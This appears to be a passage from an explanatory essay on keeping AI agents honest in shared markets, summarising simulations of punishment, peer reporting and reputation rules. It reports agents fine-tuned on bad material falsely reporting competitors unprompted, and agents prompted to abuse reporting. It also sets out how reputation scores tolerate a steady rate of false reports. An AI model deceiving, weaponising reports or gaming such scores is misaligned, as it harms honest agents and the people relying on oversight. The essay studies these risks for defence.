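Punishing an offender lowered the punisher's score and usually lowered the offender's by more. After each meal, agents compared their scores with others' and were more likely to copy a strategy that had scored higher. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues report that the agents followed their assigned strategies and that punishment helped a cooperative norm emerge from various starting mixes of strategies.

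This shows that language models can carry out a fairly complicated enforcement rule when told to, but it is weak evidence about whether the rule would last. With only eight agents, chance strongly influences which strategy spreads. The agents could also choose only among the four strategies, so none could invent a way to fake punishment. And the reluctant cooperators reform as soon as someone punishes them, which real liars may not do.

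### What happens when agents can report each other?

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, left the agents' enforcement habits alone and changed the system that acted on their reports. They simulated three competitive settings for 15 rounds each:

- **Social media:** 16 to 64 agents advertised products and competed for the votes of 64 simulated users. Their rules forbade deceptive claims.
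- **Chatbots:** 16 to 64 agents competed in pairs to give the answer that simulated users preferred.
- **Fishing:** Four to 20 agents shared a lake with 3,000 fish, and their rules required sustainable fishing and honest reports.

Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and an agent that the platform removed earned nothing more. Half of the agents in each population were bad. Some ran on a version of Qwen3-Next that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to these settings. Others had prompts that told them to win at all costs, and two of the three prompts also encouraged them to misuse the reporting system.

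At first, the platform removed every agent that anyone reported. The agents trained on bad advice and code responded by falsely reporting their competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. In the social media and chatbot settings, the platform removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, the same bad agents reported mostly real offences, probably because overfishing by others left fewer fish for them.

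Ye and Steinhardt then compared four other rules. Under *Checked*, a small language model examined every report before the platform acted. *Backfire* also removed the reporter if the report proved false. *RepVote* gave each agent a reliability score based on its past reports and examined a suspect only when the combined scores of its accusers were high enough. *EscRepVote* worked the same way, but each false report lowered the reporter's score by more than the last.

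The table compares how well each rule targets two kinds of bad agents, those trained on bad material and those told to use reports as a weapon. A score of 1 means the rule targeted bad agents no better than removing agents at random.

| Rule | Social media, trained | Chatbots, trained | Fishing, trained | Social media, told to abuse reports | Chatbots, told to abuse reports | Fishing, told to abuse reports |
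|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

No rule was always best, but EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and bad agent. Backfire worked very well against agents that made many false reports, because it removed them for doing so. But it also removed good agents when they made an honest mistake or the examiner made an error.

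### Reputation scores for reporters

Under RepVote, an agent with v correct and f false reports has a score of (2 + v)/(3 + v + f). The score starts at 2/3, just high enough for the agent's report alone to trigger an examination. It stays at 2/3 if a third of the agent's reports are false, so the agent can keep making false reports indefinitely as long as it makes two correct reports for each false one.

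EscRepVote replaces f in the formula with a sum that adds 3 for the first false report, 6 for the second, 9 for the third, and so on. An agent that makes 300 reports can then include at most nine false ones and still trigger examinations by itself, compared with 100 under RepVote.

This works against abuse, but honest agents also make mistakes. By the same formula, the score of an agent that is wrong once in every 20 reports falls below 2/3 at its sixth mistake, after about 120 reports. The score recovers briefly, then declines towards zero. The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, too short to show much of this effect. A market with long-lived agents would probably need to let old mistakes expire.

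Ye and Steinhardt tested their rules on agents that could change tactics within a run, since they could see the last five rounds and had instructions to improve. But nobody retrained the agents against the new rules, and successful agents did not multiply. The proofs about reputation scores assume that an agent makes false reports at a steady rate, so they don't cover an agent that watches its score and times its lies, or several agents that coordinate.

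The experiment also doesn't show whether good agents would keep reporting. An agent has a selfish reason to report a competitor, because removing it reduces competition, but a buyer that reports a supplier may gain nothing. Ye and Steinhardt note that voluntary reports are sparse and suggest requiring each agent to review a randomly chosen agent from time to time to stay on the platform. Like the 2018 proposal for TrueBit, this would make checking a duty. Test lies would still be useful, because an agent could otherwise fulfil the duty by approving everyone.

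### Who would leave an agreement to check?

Developers could agree that all their agents will check a minimum share of what partners tell them. Suppose ten developers of equal size do this in the example game, partnerships last ten rounds on average, and checking lowers the payoff by 0.02 per round. A developer that breaks the agreement by making its agents lie would earn 2.7 per partnership instead of 19.8, because other agents would drop them. One that only stops checking would earn 20. The agreement therefore deters developers from making their agents lie, but not from ending the checks.

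By the earlier thresholds, lying becomes profitable when the seventh developer stops checking if enforcers catch every lie, and when the fifth stops if they catch only one in five. A developer might keep checking if it knew that stopping would make lying profitable. But checking is invisible while everyone is honest, so developers may not know how many others still do it. And if customers compare earnings, each developer that checks will look about 1% worse than those that don't.

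Some scholars see enforcement as a convention, which people follow because they expect others to. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute quotes the economist Robert Sugden's view that "law enforcement just is a social convention". But in the example game, an agent has less reason to check when it expects others to check, since their checking keeps liars away. Checking becomes a convention only if agents that check also shun those that don't. An agreement among developers could require this shunning and, like Chassang's pragmatic enforcers, apply the rule only once most developers had joined.

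A neutral auditor could also send test lies to each developer's agents and publish how many the agents catch. If one report in 1,000 is a test, an agent that never checks saves 20 on average between tests, so a penalty of more than 20 for each missed test would outweigh the savings. The auditor would have to repeat the tests after each update.

The penalty should fall on the firm responsible for the agent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents do not by default care about money, freedom or reputation, so it is unclear how fines or social sanctions could deter them. Giving them such motives could be dangerous, because an agent that valued its own money might put its interests above those of the person it worked for.

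### Proposals for markets shared by several firms

Recent proposals cover some of what such an agreement would need. Carroll (2026), in *Economic Bonds and Cryptographic Identity as Digital Institutions for AI Agent Governance*, summarises a 2025 framework by Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh. The framework calls for lasting identities for agents, assets they can lose if they misbehave, records that are hard to alter, and enforcement by the parties that deal with the agents. Carroll presents a working system of this kind, but the paper comes from the company that built it and is weak evidence that the system would hold up in a real market.

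An auditor could use these identities and deposits to penalise a firm whose agent fails to catch a lie planted as a test. Unless somebody ran such tests, the identities and deposits would not give agents a reason to check one another.

Whether an agreement can work depends on where the agents meet. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. In the simplest, one organisation controls every agent and can order them all to run checks. In the second, several organisations share an environment with agreed rules, but none controls the others' agents and their incentives may conflict. In the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

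An agreement suits the second situation best, because the operator of the shared market can require test lies as a condition of entry. A developer that stopped checking would then save 0.2 per partnership but risk losing access to partnerships worth about 20 each. But the operator needs a reason to be strict. If it earns a commission on every deal, it may hesitate to expel a large developer whose agents have never lied to anyone.

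On the open internet, a developer that leaves an agreement can still trade with everyone who never joined. Reid and colleagues note that some coordination problems are beyond both individual organisations and voluntary coalitions. Maintaining an agreement to check for honesty is likely to be one of these problems wherever members can't exclude developers who leave.
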